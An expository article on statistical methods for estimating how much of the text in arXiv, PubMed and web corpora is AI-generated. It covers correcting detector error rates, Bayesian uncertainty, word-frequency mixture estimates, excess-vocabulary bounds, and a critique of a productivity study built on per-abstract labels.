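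Two detectors can also disagree mainly because they miss different amounts of AI-generated text. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of their abstracts from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged only 8.9%. Since neither had flagged any of the old originals, correcting each figure only requires dividing it by the detector's detection rate on the rewrites, which was 64% for Pangram and 38% for GPTZero. The corrected shares are 23.3% and 23.4%.

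The close match is partly luck, since it rests on about 50 flagged abstracts from one detector and 30 from the other. It still suggests that most of the gap between the two raw counts came from GPTZero's lower detection rate. It does not show that 23% is right, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the test versions. If real authors edited more lightly than it did, both detectors would miss a larger fraction than they did in the test, and both corrected shares would be too low.

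### The error added by the tests

Even when the test conditions are right, the error rates are estimates from finite samples. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected share, which in the notation above is

Var(*s*) = [ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)*s*²/*m* + *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)²/*r* ] / (1 − *a* − *b*)²

Here *n* is the number of recent abstracts, *m* the number of machine-written test abstracts and *r* the number of human-written ones. Only the first term shrinks as the corpus grows. Suppose an analyst flags 25% of 100,000 recent abstracts, and has measured a 20% miss rate on 200 machine-rewritten abstracts and a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 old human-written ones. The corrected share is 30.4%, with a 95% interval of 30.0% to 30.7% from the sampling error in the corpus alone. Including the other two terms widens the interval to between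 28.2% and 32.6%. To narrow it, the analyst would have to test more machine-rewritten abstracts, because adding preprints would barely help.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the corrected estimate is very uncertain. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data could not rule out zero. The uncertainty came mainly from the validation study, which had only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

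### Review papers on arXiv

The best-documented use of the correction on preprints began with a dispute over arXiv policy. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. In the announcement, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, arXiv said that submissions had risen across the site, especially in computer science. Elazar and Antoniak note that arXiv blamed machine-written reviews without giving figures, and they set out to measure whether reviews contained more AI writing than other papers.

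The researchers first used Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, to sort the papers in their sample into reviews (including position papers) and other papers, based on titles and abstracts. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 on 140 papers they had labeled by hand. They then estimated the AI share of each kind in two ways. The first was a mixture estimate, which models the adjective frequencies of the whole group as a blend of human and machine frequencies. The second was Pangram, which they ran on only 100 papers per month in each field to save money.

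Pangram flagged none of the computer science papers from 2020 to 2022 used to check for false positives. On the same papers, the mixture estimate put the machine-written share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers, though the true figures were close to zero. Elazar and Antoniak considered grammar tools such as Grammarly as an explanation, but decided that they change too little text and treated the result as bias.

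They corrected the mixture estimates separately for reviews and other papers and left Pangram's figures unchanged. The corrected figures for 2025, 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers, imply uncorrected figures of about 38% and 20%, so the correction nearly halved the gap between the two kinds of paper.

The correction suits a mixture estimate less well than a count of flags, because a mixture estimate doesn't flag individual abstracts. In effect, Elazar and Antoniak assume that the method's estimate for reviews rises in a straight line from 13.1% when the true share is zero to 100% when the true share is 100%. They check only the lower end of that line against data. They also acknowledge that the correction holds only if the bias has stayed the same since 2022.

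The table shows their estimates for computer science:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, mixture estimate (corrected) | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, mixture estimate (corrected) | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods give a higher share for reviews in both years, but their estimates of how fast the share grew differ. The Pangram figure for reviews is imprecise because each year's sample included only about 100 reviews. Its 95% interval for 2025 runs from roughly 33% to 53%.

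Elazar and Antoniak assume that neither method misses any machine-written text. They could not test this on recent papers, so they relied on earlier evaluations that found low error rates. The assumption makes their figures conservative. If Pangram caught only 64% of AI-written abstracts, as in the test by Karr and colleagues, its 2025 figures would rise from 43.3% to 68% for reviews and from 23.3% to 36% for other papers. Elazar and Antoniak call their results lower bounds for a different reason, which is that moderators had probably rejected some machine-written papers before they could appear on arXiv.

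Elazar and Antoniak then scaled the percentages up to the number of papers posted, which produced their main argument against the policy. In 2025, the computer science category received about 12,000 reviews and 142,000 other papers. Their estimates of how many were machine-written are:

| Year | Mixture: reviews | Mixture: other papers | Pangram: reviews | Pangram: other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
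| 2023 | 937 | 4,301 | 357 | 1,607 |
| 2024 | 2,298 | 16,060 | 868 | 5,917 |
| 2025 | 3,420 | 26,736 | 4,783 | 26,801 |

Pangram's counts for 2025 do not match its percentages. It counted 4,783 of 12,133 reviews as machine-written, which is 39.4%, not 43.3%, and 26,801 of 141,775 other papers, which is 18.9%, not 23.3%. Elazar and Antoniak do not explain the difference, but it does not affect their argument. Even if machines had written all 12,133 reviews, there would be fewer than half as many machine-written reviews as other machine-written papers. A rule aimed at reviews therefore would not cover most machine-written papers, however many reviews the detectors misclassify.

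The two methods' counts show different trends. For 2025 they almost agree, at about 30,000 and 32,000 papers, but for 2024 the mixture estimate gives 18,358 papers and Pangram only 6,785. If the mixture estimate were right every year, Pangram would have caught about 37% of machine-written papers in 2023 and 2024 and nearly all of them in 2025. This could happen if Pangram recognises newer models better than older ones, or if authors moved from light polishing to full drafts. Alternatively, the mixture estimate may have been too high in the early years or too low in 2025.

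The mixture estimate and Pangram agreed in computer science but not in mathematics. For 2025, the mixture estimate was 397 machine-written mathematics papers, while Pangram found 1,749, more than four times as many.

The effect of arXiv's policy also varies across computer science. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of the papers in the Computers and Society category but only 2.4% in Computer Vision. Across ten categories, those with more reviews tended to have higher estimated AI shares (correlation 0.886). The mixture estimate wrongly put the AI share at 13.1% for old reviews and 1.9% for other papers, so an uncorrected comparison would have made categories with many reviews look more machine-written than they were.

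### When only the abstract is machine-written

In Elazar and Antoniak's full-text check, Pangram flagged 57.9% of the papers again. The rate was 59.2% for ordinary papers (216 of 365) and 50.8% for reviews (33 of 65). Reviews still had the higher share overall; in 2025, Pangram flagged the full text of 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers.

The false positive rate used in the correction depends on whether the count is of abstracts or papers. Flagging a machine-written abstract on a human-written paper is correct in a count of abstracts but a false positive in a count of papers. The abstract test flagged 23.3% of non-review papers. If the full-text figure of 16% is correct, then in every 100 papers the abstract test wrongly flagged 7.3 of the 84 with a human-written body, a false positive rate of about 9%.

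Abstracts from before ChatGPT can't be used to measure this rate. Papers of this mixed kind hardly existed in 2021, when authors couldn't yet paste a finished paper into ChatGPT and ask for an abstract. Pangram's perfect record on old abstracts is therefore evidence that the abstracts it flags are AI-generated, but not that the rest of each paper is.

### Uncertainty about both error rates

Elazar and Antoniak computed the interval around each mixture estimate by resampling the papers 30,000 times. The interval shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample, but it treats the 13.1% bias and the zero miss rate as exact. A Bayesian model instead treats the share and both error rates as unknown.

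The calculation starts from a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each value of the share, the false positive rate and the detection rate is before the analyst looks at the corpus. For each combination of the three, the model computes the expected flagged fraction. It then raises the weight of combinations that make the observed flags and the detector's test results likely, and lowers the weight of the rest. Adding up the weights for each value of the share gives the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior's total weight. The estimated share cannot fall below zero or above 100%, because the prior gives those values no weight.

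If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 25% of the corpus, and the analyst believes only that its detection rate is between 60% and 95%, the estimated share of AI-generated abstracts ranges from about 26% to 40%. Adding more abstracts hardly narrows this range, because a 26% share with a 95% detection rate and a 40% share with a 60% detection rate would produce about the same number of flags. Only outside evidence about the detection rate can distinguish between them.

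The method became well known in a dispute over a medical survey. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the makeup of the sample, they reported that 2.5–4.2% of the county had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, showed that the survey could not support that estimate. In validation, the test had correctly cleared 399 of 401 uninfected samples. This suggests a false positive rate of about 0.5%, but the rate could have been as high as 1.5%, enough to produce all 50 positives. Without the adjustment for sample makeup, their model gave an interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infected share.

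Uncertainty about misses became a problem in the same data when the researchers added more validation studies, only three of which had measured the detection rate. Gelman and Carpenter let that rate vary between studies, with a weak assumption about how much, and the upper end of the interval jumped to 16%. When they assumed that detection rates probably vary only modestly, it fell back to 2.1%. An analyst with a few conflicting detection rates for language models faces the same choice and can't settle it from the data alone.

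*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026) applies this approach to AI detection on a large scale. The researchers sampled 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on those with English text.

Nearly every flag in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 is false, so they can be used to estimate the false positive rate, as old abstracts are in an arXiv count. The researchers let this rate vary with language, page length, type of website and how well connected the site was. This mattered because the open Pangram had flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

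Detection rates came from collections of text of known origin. On English text, the open Pangram's rate ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the collection, and the researchers included this variation in their model instead of averaging the rates. Including test data that overlapped with Pangram's training data would have raised the measured detection rate for fully AI-generated English text from about 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated share of such pages by roughly a fifth.

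The researchers also allowed each error rate to shift once after 2021, because later pages might differ from the test data. They applied the shift to the log-odds of each rate *p*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which keeps the rate between 0 and 100%. For detection rates, the shift had a prior standard deviation of 0.25, so a rate of 72% would typically end up between 67% and 77%.

The model estimated that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. When the researchers fixed the error rates at their pre-2022 values, the estimate rose to 27.7% and the model fitted the data much worse. Across 15 versions of the model that let both the error rates and AI use change over time, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%.

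The narrow interval still depends on how much the error rates could change. The detection rates moved further from their test values than was likely under the prior, so the test collections were a poor guide to real web pages. Two detectors with unrelated errors can check each other, but Binoculars was barely better than chance on web pages, so most of the information came from the open Pangram.

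In a smaller trial, the researchers let the false positive rate drift gradually between snapshots instead of shifting once. The estimate for the end of the period then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. When a detector flags more pages each month, either people are using AI more or the detector is making more mistakes on human writing, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which. The researchers settled on a single shift and say their estimate for the latest months depends on that choice.

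## Estimating the share from word frequencies without judging each abstract

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share without judging each abstract. It finds the blend of human and machine writing that best explains the words of a whole collection, and takes the machine part of that blend as the share, written α (alpha). Counting flagged abstracts, by contrast, requires judging every abstract and then correcting the total with error rates from other texts. The mixture estimates that Elazar and Antoniak compare with Pangram's counts use this method.

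### A corpus as a blend of two kinds of sentence

The analyst starts from the same two collections that train a detector, old human text and machine-written text, and cuts them into sentences. For each word *t* in a chosen vocabulary, *p*(*t*) is the fraction of human sentences that contain the word at least once, and *q*(*t*) is the same fraction for the machine sentences. From these the analyst can work out how probable any sentence *x* would be if a human had written it:

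*P*(*x*) = ∏ *p*(*t*) for the words in *x* × ∏ (1 − *p*(*t*)) for the vocabulary words not in *x*

The probability for a machine, *Q*(*x*), has the same form with *q* in place of *p*. As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary had only two words. "Underscore" appears in 2% of human sentences and 12% of machine ones, and "the" in 60% and 50%. A sentence with "underscore" but without "the" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 under the human frequencies and 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06 under the machine ones, which is 7.5 times as high. Both the presence of "underscore" and the absence of "the" raise this ratio.

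If a fraction α of the sentences in a corpus came from a model, the probability of seeing sentence *x* is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)

The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all *N* sentences, or, more conveniently, adds up their logarithms:

*L*(α) = Σ log[ (1 − α)*P*(*xᵢ*) + α*Q*(*xᵢ*) ]

A computer then searches between 0 and 1 for the α that makes *L* largest, which is the value under which the observed sentences are most likely. This method, called maximum likelihood estimation, takes very little computation because the only preparation is counting words.

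### Why the total can be right when the sentences are unclear

Setting the slope of *L* to zero and rearranging gives a condition that the best α has to satisfy:

α = (1/*N*) Σ α*Q*(*xᵢ*) / *D*(*xᵢ*)

Each term in the sum is the probability that a model wrote sentence *i*, given its words, and α is the average of those probabilities. A doubtful sentence adds a fraction such as 0.3 or 0.6 to the total, whereas a detector with a threshold would count that sentence as 0 or 1.

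One word is enough to see this work. Take a word that appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of rewritten ones and 4% of the sentences in a new corpus. With a single word, the best α is the one that makes the blend contain the word exactly as often as the corpus does:

α = (4% − 2%) / (12% − 2%) = 20%

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again. The word acts as a very poor detector, with a false positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 12%.

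In a corpus of 10,000 sentences, 400 contain the word. If α is 20%, 240 of those 400 are rewritten and 160 are human, so a sentence with the word has a 60% chance of being rewritten. The other 1,760 rewritten sentences are among the 9,600 without the word, so each of those 9,600 has an 18.3% chance of being rewritten. Adding up the chances gives 400 × 0.60 + 9,600 × 0.183, or about 2,000 sentences, which is 20%. The total is right even though anyone who used the word to accuse individual authors would be wrong 40% of the time and would miss 88% of the rewritten sentences.

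The estimate is right on average because the probabilities are calibrated. Of the sentences with a 60% chance of having been rewritten, 60% were, and the estimate already accounts for the other 40%. With 10,000 sentences, chance alone still leaves a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 24%. Using thousands of words narrows the interval because each word adds some evidence.

All of this depends on *p* and *q* being right for the corpus. Suppose that the authors in question use newer models, which put the word in only 7% of their sentences. The observed 4% has not changed, but the answer has:

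| Rewritten sentences that contain the word | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| 12% | 20% |
| 7% | 40% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 3.5% | 133% |

An analyst whose reference sentences came from the older model would report 20% when the true share is 40%. The value in the last row is impossible, but the search stops at 1, so the program would report 100%. With a real vocabulary, the errors in different words may partly cancel, or they may all shift the estimate in the same direction.

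The formula for *P*(*x*) is also an approximation, because it treats words as independent evidence, as the simplest word-count detectors do. Analysts therefore need to test the method on corpora whose true share of AI-generated abstracts they know.

### Testing the method on known mixtures

Liang and colleagues built such corpora by mixing human and machine text in fixed proportions. They started with peer reviews for AI conferences and used only adjectives as the vocabulary. After fitting on reviews from one conference, they estimated the machine share in later reviews from the same conference to within 1.8 percentage points, and in reviews from two other conferences to within 2.4. The best of three alternative detectors they tried was off by up to 6.2 points on the same conference and 11.2 on the other two.

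In two further tests on the reviews, the estimate rose slightly when ChatGPT only corrected typing and grammar. When ChatGPT expanded short outlines into full reviews, the estimate closely matched the true share of such reviews. So α mostly excludes proofread text but includes text that a model wrote from a person's ideas.

When fitted to GPT-3.5 text, the method also gave accurate results on GPT-4 text. This is weaker evidence that it would work on later models, because the style changed much more with GPT-5.

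### The estimates for 1.12 million papers

The best-known application to scientific papers is a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, of which 861,253 came from arXiv, 205,094 from bioRxiv and the rest from 15 Nature group journals. They sampled up to 2,000 papers a month from each source or field. This time they used every word instead of only adjectives, which narrowed the intervals, and generated the machine text with their two-step method of outlining and rewriting.

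They fitted the word frequencies on papers from 2020 and tested them on 3,000 papers from January to November 2022, so the test includes more than a year of ordinary change in scientific writing. Into these they mixed rewritten text at true shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The estimate was always within 3.5 percentage points of the truth. For abstracts, the results were:

| Source | α, November 2022 | α, September 2024 |
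|---|---|---|
| arXiv computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| arXiv electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Nature group journals | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| arXiv mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% |

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the estimates in the middle column are almost entirely error. That error is about a tenth of the later figure for computer science and a third of the later figure for mathematics. The share certainly rose in computer science. It also rose in mathematics, but the size of that rise is much less certain.

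The published intervals are narrow, at 21.7% to 23.3% for computer science and 7.1% to 8.3% for mathematics, but they cover only sampling error. The error in the test mixtures was up to 3.5 percentage points, several times the intervals' margins, and even this was a favourable case because the team had made the rewrites in the mixtures itself. The test shows that the method can handle two years of drift in human writing, but it doesn't measure how closely the team's rewrites resemble what authors get from ChatGPT.

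Liang and colleagues also report that the method overestimates the share when it is low and underestimates it when it is high. They tested mixtures only up to 25%, and their September 2024 estimate for computer science was already close to that. The study therefore doesn't show how far the estimate would fall short at a true share of 40% or 60%. This matters for abstracts from 2025 and 2026, for which other methods estimate shares well above 25%.

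α is a share of all the sentences in a month's abstracts, regardless of which abstract each came from. The estimate would therefore be 22.5% if a model had rewritten every sentence in 22.5% of abstracts and none in the rest, or if it had rewritten two or three sentences in every ten-sentence abstract. In the second case, every author would have used a model.

The method does allow comparisons between groups of abstracts. Liang and colleagues fitted α separately for computer scientists who had posted at least three first-author preprints in 2023 and for those who had posted fewer, and got 22.9% and 20.0% for September 2024. The estimate was 23.0% for abstracts that closely resembled another paper's and 18.7% for more distinctive ones. These gaps are meaningful only if the method makes the same error on both groups' human writing. It may not, since Elazar and Antoniak found that it gave much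 higher estimates for old review papers than for other old papers.

### Why two teams found 18% and 35%

In early 2024, two teams published estimates for computer science abstracts on arXiv. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*, a first version of the study above, put the share at 17.5% in February 2024. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, put it at about 35%. Their last batch of abstracts was slightly older, from mid-October 2023 to early January 2024, so their estimate should have been lower, since use was rising.

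Geng and Trotta worked with word frequencies per abstract and a linear regression. For each word they took its average frequency before ChatGPT, *f*\*, and the relative change *r* that GPT-3.5 made to it when it revised old abstracts. If a model has touched a share η of the text, the word's observed frequency *f* should move by

*f* − *f*\* = η × *f*\* × *r*

For example, GPT-3.5 cut the word "is" in computer science abstracts from 2.01 uses per abstract to 1.73, a drop of 0.28. If "is" fell by 0.10 in real abstracts (an invented figure), η would be 0.10/0.28, or 36%. Each word gives its own answer. Geng and Trotta combined them by least squares, which gives most weight to the words that the model changes most:

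η = Σ *h x* / Σ *x*²

where *h* is a word's observed change and *x* = *f*\**r* is the change that a complete rewrite would cause. They chose the words by trying different sets on mixtures with known shares from 0% to 50%, a wider range than Liang and colleagues tested. Many of the useful words are dull ones such as "is" and "are", whose decline is hard to blame on a new research topic.

The two methods differ in several ways, but a difference in units does not explain the gap. Geng and Trotta define η as a share of abstracts, but in practice it is a share of text, much like α. If a model reworded half of every abstract, the word frequencies would move half as far as in a complete rewrite, and η would be 50%.

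The more likely cause is the machine text that each team used for comparison. Geng and Trotta told GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences", which leaves much of the author's wording in place. Liang and colleagues had the model write from an outline, which removes most of it. Lightly revised text differs less from human text, so a larger share of it is needed to explain the same change in the corpus. In the one-word example, a reference frequency of 7% instead of 12% doubled the estimate, but those numbers are invented, so they don't show how much of the gap between 17.5% and 35% comes from the choice of comparison text.

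Geng and Trotta tested which way a different prompt shifts the estimates. They kept the same reference text and made new test mixtures with another prompt: "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper." Most of the estimates were too high, probably because the new prompt changed the words more than the old one did. They point out that, by the same logic, η could exceed 1 if authors used still more specific prompts. They prefer to call η "LLM impact" rather than a proportion.

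Neither team ran the other's procedure on its own abstracts, so nobody has measured how much of the gap each difference accounts for. Both figures can be correct, because one estimates the share if every user had a model write from an outline, and the other estimates it if every user asked for a simple revision. Authors do both, and also use models in ways that neither team simulated.

### Fitting several models at once

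An analyst who does not know which model the authors used can include several in the blend. Suppose an older model uses word A in 12% of its sentences and a newer one in 7%, against 2% for humans. Word B appears in 3% of sentences by humans and by the older model, but in 13% of the newer model's. In the corpus, A appears in 4% of sentences and B in 5%. Only the newer model uses B more often than humans do, so its share is 2/10, or 20%. That share explains one point of the two-point rise in A. The older model must account for the other point, so its share is 1/10, or 10%, and the total is 30%. Fitting word A with only the older model would have given 20%, and with only the newer model 40%.

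Geng and colleagues estimated the shares of human and AI writing styles in arXiv abstracts up to early 2026, using eleven model versions and two prompts. They fitted the shares to the frequencies of 2,741 common words, requiring each share to lie between 0 and 1 and all of them, including the human share, to add up to 1. The share in the style of GPT-3.5 rose and then fell, as expected if authors moved on to newer models. The estimates for months before October 2022 were close to zero.

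The estimated share for each model is much less reliable than the total. To separate two models, the fit needs words that they use at different rates. If the models are nearly alike, it can move some of the share from one to the other and still match the observed word frequencies almost as well. The models in this study were fairly similar. When Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of two models had revised an abstract, accuracy was typically 80–90%, where guessing would give 50%. With four models it was about 60%. When Geng and colleagues based the estimates on only 126 very common words, such as "the" and "this", the estimates fluctuated more, probably because different models use those words at similar rates.

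Adding language models to the mixture also helps only with text from those models. If scientists switch to a model that isn't included, the fit will assign its text to whichever sources it most resembles, possibly including human writing.

### Turning α into a label for each abstract

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, investigated whether scientists post more papers once they start using a language model. They needed to know who had started and when, which can't be worked out from a share for a whole corpus. They studied preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a server for the social sciences, law and the humanities.

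They ran the method of Liang and colleagues on one abstract at a time, so each abstract had its own α. The machine word frequencies came from GPT-3.5 rewrites of abstracts from January to October 2022. They labeled an abstract LLM-assisted if it was posted after December 2022 and its α was above 0.1.

This loses the method's main advantage, which is that the uncertainties average out over 30,000 sentences. An abstract may have only eight sentences, so an α of 0.1 amounts to less than one. A single unusual phrase by a human author could push the abstract past the cut-off.

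Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for the cut-off, and they give two reasons for choosing 0.1. First, most abstracts have an α near zero, but there is a second cluster at higher values, and 0.1 is about one standard deviation below that cluster's mean. Second, scores above about 0.1 were more common in abstracts from 2023 onward, after ChatGPT's release, than in those from 2022, while lower scores were rarer.

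The second reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model helped with 20% of the recent abstracts and the other 80% have the same spread of scores as in 2022. Where the ratio is 1, the score is as common as it was in 2022, so 80% of the abstracts right at the cut-off would be unassisted. Assisted abstracts would become the majority only where the ratio exceeds 1.6. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore marks where the evidence starts to favour a model, well before a model becomes the more likely explanation.

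Their supplement tests the choice by repeating the main analysis with other cut-offs. The table gives the estimated rise in an author's monthly output after the first labeled abstract:

| Cut-off for α | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37.1% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| 0.1 (main analysis) | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| 0.15 | 32.5% | 41.7% | 56.4% |
| 0.2 | 29.7% | 33.0% | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | 20.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |

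The effect stays positive at every cut-off, but on bioRxiv it shrinks by almost three quarters from the lowest to the highest. Kusumegi and colleagues think a high cut-off puts authors who use a model lightly in the comparison group, which would hide part of a real effect. In another check, they counted only abstracts above 0.5 as assisted and only those below 0.1 as human, and left out authors with an unclear abstract before their first clear one. The estimates rose to 37.5% on arXiv and 63.7% on bioRxiv.

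They also changed the reference model. With rewrites by an older version of GPT-3.5, the α values were higher overall, and their correlation with the original values on arXiv was only 0.58. With rewrites by Meta's Llama 2, the correlation was 0.54. In both cases they had to raise the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.3, after which the main results looked similar. This is the clearest evidence that the estimated share for a corpus depends on the reference model. The problem is more serious for single abstracts, because even two versions of GPT-3.5 often disagreed about which ones looked machine-written.

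Other detectors agreed with the labels to varying degrees. The correlation between α and GPTZero's score was 0.64 on a sample of arXiv abstracts. For a detector based on grammatical features, the correlation was 0.30 on arXiv and 0.15 on bioRxiv.

### What mislabeled authors do to the productivity result

Kusumegi and colleagues date an author's adoption of language models to the month of their first labeled abstract and assume continued use from then on. A false label can therefore cause someone who has never used ChatGPT to be counted as an adopter. A co-author's use of it can do the same, because the label applies to everyone on the paper. To check whether co-authors affected the result, the researchers used bioRxiv's author contribution statements to keep only adopters who had helped write their first labeled paper. The rise in output remained much the same.

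If the false labels fell on authors and months at random, they would mostly blur the difference between adopters and others, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. But they don't fall at random. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that an author who posts more papers has more chances to get a label. If each paper has a probability *p* of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is

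1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 20%, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 20% in a month with one paper and 59% in a month with four. The month of an author's first flag is therefore likely to have more papers than usual. Kusumegi and colleagues left that month out of their main estimates for this reason, but the month before it is also a problem. By definition it has no flagged papers, and months without a flag tend to have few papers. Later months can include flagged papers, so output returns to the author's average, which looks like a gain.

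Renault and colleagues calculate the false gain for an author whose monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean μ. Expected output is μ(1 − *p*) in the month before the first flag and μ afterwards. With a *p* of 20%, output appears to rise by a quarter although the author's mean output has not changed. They simulated 100,000 such authors 1,000 times, and the standard test found a positive effect in 99.8% of runs. When they assigned the adoption dates at random instead, the test found one in 4.9% of runs, about the rate expected by chance.

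They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with rules that cannot detect AI use:

| What counts as a flag | Average effect after the first flag |
|---|---|
| α above 0.1, as in the original | 0.36 |
| The abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 |
| Random flags | 0.30 |
| α above 0.1, but on abstracts from before ChatGPT | 0.11 |

The figures are regression coefficients on a logarithmic scale. Flagging the word "paper" produced as large an apparent rise in productivity as flagging signs of ChatGPT. In the last row, the detector was applied to abstracts that no chatbot could have written, so every adopter it identified was a false positive, yet output still seemed to rise.

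The effect in the table of cut-offs may shrink at higher cut-offs simply because fewer papers are flagged. When papers were flagged at random, the false gain was 0.16 with a tenth of papers flagged and 0.44 with three tenths flagged, so the effect would shrink as the cut-off rises even if language models had no influence on output. Light users in the comparison group would produce the same pattern, and the table alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

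Renault and colleagues do not claim that language models leave productivity unchanged, and they do not estimate how much of the 36% is real. A more accurate detector would not solve the problem, because an author who really does use a model, but only for one paper in five, is also most likely to first use one in a busy month. Separating the effect from the artefact would require an adoption date from a source other than the papers, such as the day an author's university bought access to a chatbot.

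## Excess words and the baseline nobody can observe

Unlike mixture estimates, excess-word estimates do not require machine-written text. The analyst looks for words that suddenly became more common in real abstracts after ChatGPT's release, extends each word's earlier trend to the present, and attributes any use above that trend to language models. The idea comes from excess mortality, the number of deaths during a pandemic beyond what was expected from earlier years. Both methods depend on a baseline nobody can observe, which here is how scientists would write today if language models did not exist.

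### Finding the words that rose

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they measured the share of each year's abstracts that contain it. They predicted the 2024 share using only 2021 and 2022. If a hypothetical word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.2% in 2022, they would add 0.2 percentage points for each of the next two years and predict 4.6% in 2024. If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they used its 2022 share as the prediction, which makes any excess over the prediction smaller.

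In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and "underscores" was 13.8 times as common. Ordinary words had a larger excess in absolute terms. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

To find out whether such jumps are normal, Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. During the Covid pandemic, words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" did. The number of words with a clear surplus reached 190 in 2021 and 454 in 2024. The researchers sorted these words into subject and style without seeing which year each came from. Almost all the pandemic words name a subject, while almost all the 2024 words concern style, and two-thirds of the style words are verbs. A new research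 topic can make "remdesivir" common, but it is unlikely to make "delves", "showcasing" and "notably" common at the same time.

The method picks words whose use rose in 2024 and then uses the same words to measure that rise. It would therefore also pick a word that scientists had begun to favour for reasons unrelated to AI. Few words rose sharply in the years before Covid, which suggests that this seldom happens on a large scale.

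### Two lower bounds from one word

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the PubMed study, use excess word frequency to estimate the share of abstracts written with AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in their biomedical corpus, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts 33%. If the prediction is right, 33% of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so language models must have helped write at least the other 17%. The difference between the observed and predicted frequencies is called the frequency gap.

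The gap is too low for two reasons. A model may have edited an abstract without adding "these", and it may have edited some of the 330 abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model helped write, *q* the observed frequency of the word, *p* its frequency in human writing and *m* its frequency in model-assisted writing. The word acts as a crude detector, so the Rogan-Gladen correction gives

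β = (*q* − *p*) / (*m* − *p*)

Nobody knows *m*, which depends on the models and prompts that authors really used. But it cannot be more than 1, since a word can't appear in more than 100% of abstracts. Replacing *m* with 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) ≥ *q* − *p*

For "these", this tighter bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

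### From one word to hundreds

Kobak and colleagues used the frequency gap but counted abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. They did this for two sets with no words in common. The first, 291 rare words found by a computer search, had a gap of 13.6%. The second, ten common words chosen by hand, including "across", "crucial" and "within", had a gap of 13.4%. They averaged the two and concluded that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), used data only up to June 2024 and put the figure at 10%. For comparison, the four main Covid words had a gap of 6.9% in 2021.

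The two sets agree closely, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd words. But 13.5% could still be well below the true share, because both sets miss assisted abstracts that contain none of their words. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true share is closer to the highest values they found in any group of papers, which were above 30%.

Holzwarth and colleagues get closer to the true share by combining the tighter bound with a larger set of words. The table uses invented frequencies to show why this works. A model has helped with 40% of the abstracts in every row:

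| Words counted | Human abstracts with at least one | Assisted abstracts with at least one | All abstracts with at least one | Frequency gap | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common word | 33% | 60% | 43.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| Many rare words | 20% | 60% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 20% |
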